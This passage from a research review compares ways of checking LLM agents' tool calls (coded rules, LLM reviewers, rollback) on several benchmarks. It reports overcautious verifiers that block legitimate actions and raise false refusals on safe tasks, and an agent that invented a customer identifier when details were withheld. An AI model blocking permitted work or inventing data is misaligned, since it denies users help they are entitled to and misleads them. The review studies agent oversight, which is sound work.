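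In the two-party mode, the agent and a simulated customer both act on the same system and have to coordinate through conversation. For this mode, the table compares using the full set of checks with using no checks.

| Model | No checks | All checks | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 24.6% | 55.3% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 59.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 44.5% | 59.4% | 27% |

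In solo mode, the same checks removed at least 70% of each model's failures. The difference is likely because a verifier can block the agent's bad calls but can't make the customer follow instructions. With the checks, all three models scored within about four points of each other, which also suggests a limit that the checks don't address.

Checks based on the policy and observed failures raised Qwen3-30B's score on the retail tasks from 34.2% to 44.7%, a much smaller gain than on the telecoms tasks.

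### When vague rules block legitimate actions

The telecoms policy contains fairly exact rules, such as a limit on how much data an agent can add. AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, contains only descriptions of common failures. One is calling a tool before obtaining the necessary information, but the description doesn't specify what information is necessary. Bhat and colleagues had a language model turn these descriptions into lists of tools to block and calls that must come first.

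| Checks | Safety score | Helpfulness on tasks that can be done safely | Helpfulness on tasks that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 98.2% | 72.3% |
| Policy | 58.3% | 95.4% | 64.7% |
| Policy and task-specific | 72.3% | 89.3% | 59.2% |

The drop in the last column is desirable, since helping with those tasks means doing something unsafe, but the drop in the column before it comes from false alarms. The share of safe tasks on which the agent was unhelpful rose from 1.8% to 4.6% with policy checks and to 10.7% with both kinds of checks. Bhat and colleagues say the vague policy led their verifiers to err on the side of caution. The instructions for writing the task-specific rules may have added to the problem, because they describe finding tools to block as the primary job, although they also warn against obstructing genuine requests.

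In the two-state model, a false alarm followed by pure rollback only adds a redraw. But when a fixed rule blocks a tool the task needs, redrawing doesn't help, because the rule will block the same call every time. The agent can then succeed only if another tool can do the same job.

### When a language model does the blocking

Many policies are too loose to turn into code, so some systems have a language model review each proposed action. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a paper from Apple, tested this with GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer. If the reviewer objected to a tool call, the agent saw the reviewer's comments and could revise the call, for up to five rounds. The average score on τ²-bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, but all of the gain came from the telecoms tasks, where the score rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Scores on the airline and retail tasks fell slightly.

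Every call had to wait for the reviewer, and the average conversation went from 159 seconds to 384. On a separate benchmark of single tool calls, the reviewer also rejected valid calls as incomplete because they had no results, although they hadn't run yet. An explicit instruction about this reduced unnecessary review rounds from 23% of cases to 8%.

With a better reviewer, o3-mini, the system corrected 36.8% of wrong calls on that benchmark and spoiled 11.7% of right ones. Ta and colleagues call this a benefit-to-risk ratio of about three to one, but it doesn't account for how many calls were right to begin with. At these rates, a reviewer would improve only agents that are right less than about 76% of the time. GPT-4o was right about 90% of the time, and its accuracy still rose slightly, so the two rates and the accuracy figures were probably measured on different mixes of calls.

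*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on the airline and retail tasks of the older τ-bench. Two small open models each acted as both agent and verifier. The verifier could reject a proposed action up to three times in a turn, after which the system accepted the last proposal. A success counted as safe only if the agent broke no rule at any point. The table compares agents without a verifier with agents whose verifier knew the policy.

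| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that verifiers intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions but that agents rarely recovered after a rejection. They conclude that the verifiers spot violations well but the agents can't find a permitted alternative. Verification and planning together multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

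The paper's figures only partly support this explanation. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes with a verifier still contained a violation, so the verifier must have missed some. Forced acceptance after three rejections can't account for this, because it happened in only 28 of 1,980 conversations. Recovery also looks low partly because the agents rarely succeeded, even in conversations with no errors or rejections, where the success rate was 21.3%. In conversations with only verifier rejections, it was 18.7%.

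The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one case, a customer declined to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. A language model checking the call may not detect the error. Sah and colleagues suggest having a program reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. Like the refund check, this compares a value in the call with a value in the record.

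The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls this finding important but rates its certainty as very low, because nobody has independently replicated it. The study doesn't show that blocking fails in general. Interwhen's program-based checks worked far better on the telecoms tasks, though with a different model and benchmark.

### Restoring the environment or giving feedback alone

Once an action has run, an agent can learn from feedback what went wrong, but feedback can't restore a file the agent has overwritten. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. They compared their full method with one version that kept the lessons but never restored the environment, and another that restored the environment but discarded the lessons. All three used DeepSeek-V3.

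| Method | Tasks solved | Partial progress, from 0 to 1 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons only | 70.5% | 0.738 | 36.5 |
| Restoring only | 69.4% | 0.801 | 46.7 |
| Both | 76.8% | 0.813 | 42.4 |

An agent with no recovery method solved 67.9% of the tasks and scored 0.779 for progress. Each component alone helped only a little, while the combination added about nine points. Restoring without lessons took the most steps, probably because the agent repeated failed approaches.

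Recovery uses steps that the agent could otherwise use for the task. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, a feedback-only method with the strongest model solved 52.6% of the tasks, while the full method solved 50.7%. Yu and colleagues partly attribute the full method's lower score to the 24-step limit, which left little time to use the restored state.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restoring an earlier state helps an agent that also receives feedback, using 82 software engineering assignments. After each submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed to meet. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it continued from the current files. It completed more when it could return both its files and its context to an earlier checkpoint and keep a summary of the failed attempt. Returning to a checkpoint also worked better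 than restarting from the beginning with notes, and the three methods ranked in the same order for GPT-5.4 mini.

Every assignment could be solved without going back, so restoring helped even when the damage was repairable in principle. However, the runs had no limit on steps or tokens and ended only after five consecutive failures on the same requirement. Some of the advantage may therefore come from agents working longer.

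Zhuang and colleagues also tested a safety model that reviewed each action before it ran. GPT-5.4 did much worse with this review than without it, while GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well either way. The review could reject dangerous commands, but it didn't help when an agent followed a poor plan through a series of harmless commands.

Acting in an environment also makes it harder to choose how far back to go. *SetupX* (2026), a system that installs software projects, saves a snapshot before each attempted fix, because a fix can appear to work and then cause a conflict several steps later. The agent can then go back several snapshots at once, to a point before the fix that caused the conflict. AgentRewind's checkpoints cover only the files in the agent's workspace, so restoring them doesn't undo a request the agent has already sent to an outside service.
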